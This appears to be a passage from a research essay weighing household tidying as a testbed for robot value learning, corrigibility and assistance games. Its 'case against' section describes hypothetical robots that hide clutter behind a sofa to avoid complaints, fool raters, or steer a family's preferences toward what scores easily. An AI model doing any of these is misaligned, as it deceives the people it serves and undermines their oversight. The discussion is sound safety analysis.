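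*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of explicit objectives can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game where the human and the agent may see different things. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects to the premise that the AI is already trying to satisfy human preferences, because getting it to do so is an unsolved problem. It instead proposes changing any given goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates.

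For a household, these proposals support a stop button and a separate check on what the robot puts in the bin. The stop button can save a drawing only if someone sees the robot take it, while the check also works when nobody is home.

### The case for tidying as a testbed

Many researchers already use household tasks to study value learning. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 15 activities, including tidying, cleaning and packing. One preference in the benchmark is for things to lie flat on a table instead of in stacks, and the paper treats following it as value alignment. Han and colleagues use homes to study choices closer to moral ones. In one of their scenes, a robot finds water spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and must decide whether to mop the floor or comfort her. They argue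 that tests of household robots should cover such choices as well as task completion and safety.

It is debatable whether success at tidying is evidence about learning human values in general. The points below are inferences from the tidying studies, not their findings.

Tidying lets researchers test a robot on preferences people actually have. In the studies of FLEX and of Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, researchers told participants what to want so the result could be scored. With tidying, people can bring their own preferences, which vary widely, and still say whether the robot got them right. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise earlier assistance-game experiments for having few goals and for making them unrealistic, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Even twenty objects and eight surfaces allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, arrangements, and people care about many of the differences between them.

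Tidying also offers a low-risk way to test the main objection to assistance games. A researcher could take a robot's list of reasons for keeping things, delete one, such as "a family member made it", and then give the robot objects that matter only for that reason. The researcher would count how many corrections the robot needs before it leaves such objects alone, and record whether it ever asks what it has missed. Using copies of the drawings would ensure that nobody loses anything.

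### The case against

Most tidying mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Being 80% sure may be enough for shelving a jar, but a method that works well at that level of certainty might be useless where a single failure is unacceptable. Throwing things away is closer to such cases, but researchers have hardly tested it.

Mary can also judge the result by opening a cupboard. People increasingly ask AI systems for work they can't check so easily, such as a long piece of software. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a system that learns from people's ratings can gain by fooling them into approving unhelpful work. A tidying robot gains little by misleading anyone if its score depends on where things really are. If it learned from a lack of complaints, it would gain by pushing clutter behind the sofa. Testers could observe that, but someone would eventually look behind the sofa anyway,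 so they would learn little about deception that people can't uncover.

Assistance games usually treat the person's goal as fixed, too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. A robot designed to maximize the final reward may then do better by steering the player towards whichever task yields the most reward. A tidying robot could similarly get a family used to the baskets that are easiest for it to fill, and most tidying tests are too short to show this.

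Researchers can learn more from a method's failure at tidying than from its success. If a method can't learn to keep a drawing when the family is cooperative and can see every result, researchers have little reason to trust it in harder conditions. A method that does learn this may still fail when people can't check its work or when the system gains by misleading them.

A preference about shelves may also differ in kind from a moral value. Mary can hardly be wrong about where she wants her own mugs, but she can be wrong about whether it is fair to throw out Tom's drawing. A robot that predicted her choices perfectly would repeat any unfairness in them. Tom also has a claim of his own, but the standard assistance game has one human and one reward, so it cannot represent conflicts between residents.

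The two kinds of preference overlap in a home. A robot that spares the drawing because Tom would be hurt is considering someone other than the person giving it orders. A tidying benchmark could include such cases by adding other people's belongings, private letters and a bin. If it has only shelves, a robot can get a perfect score without considering anyone except its user.
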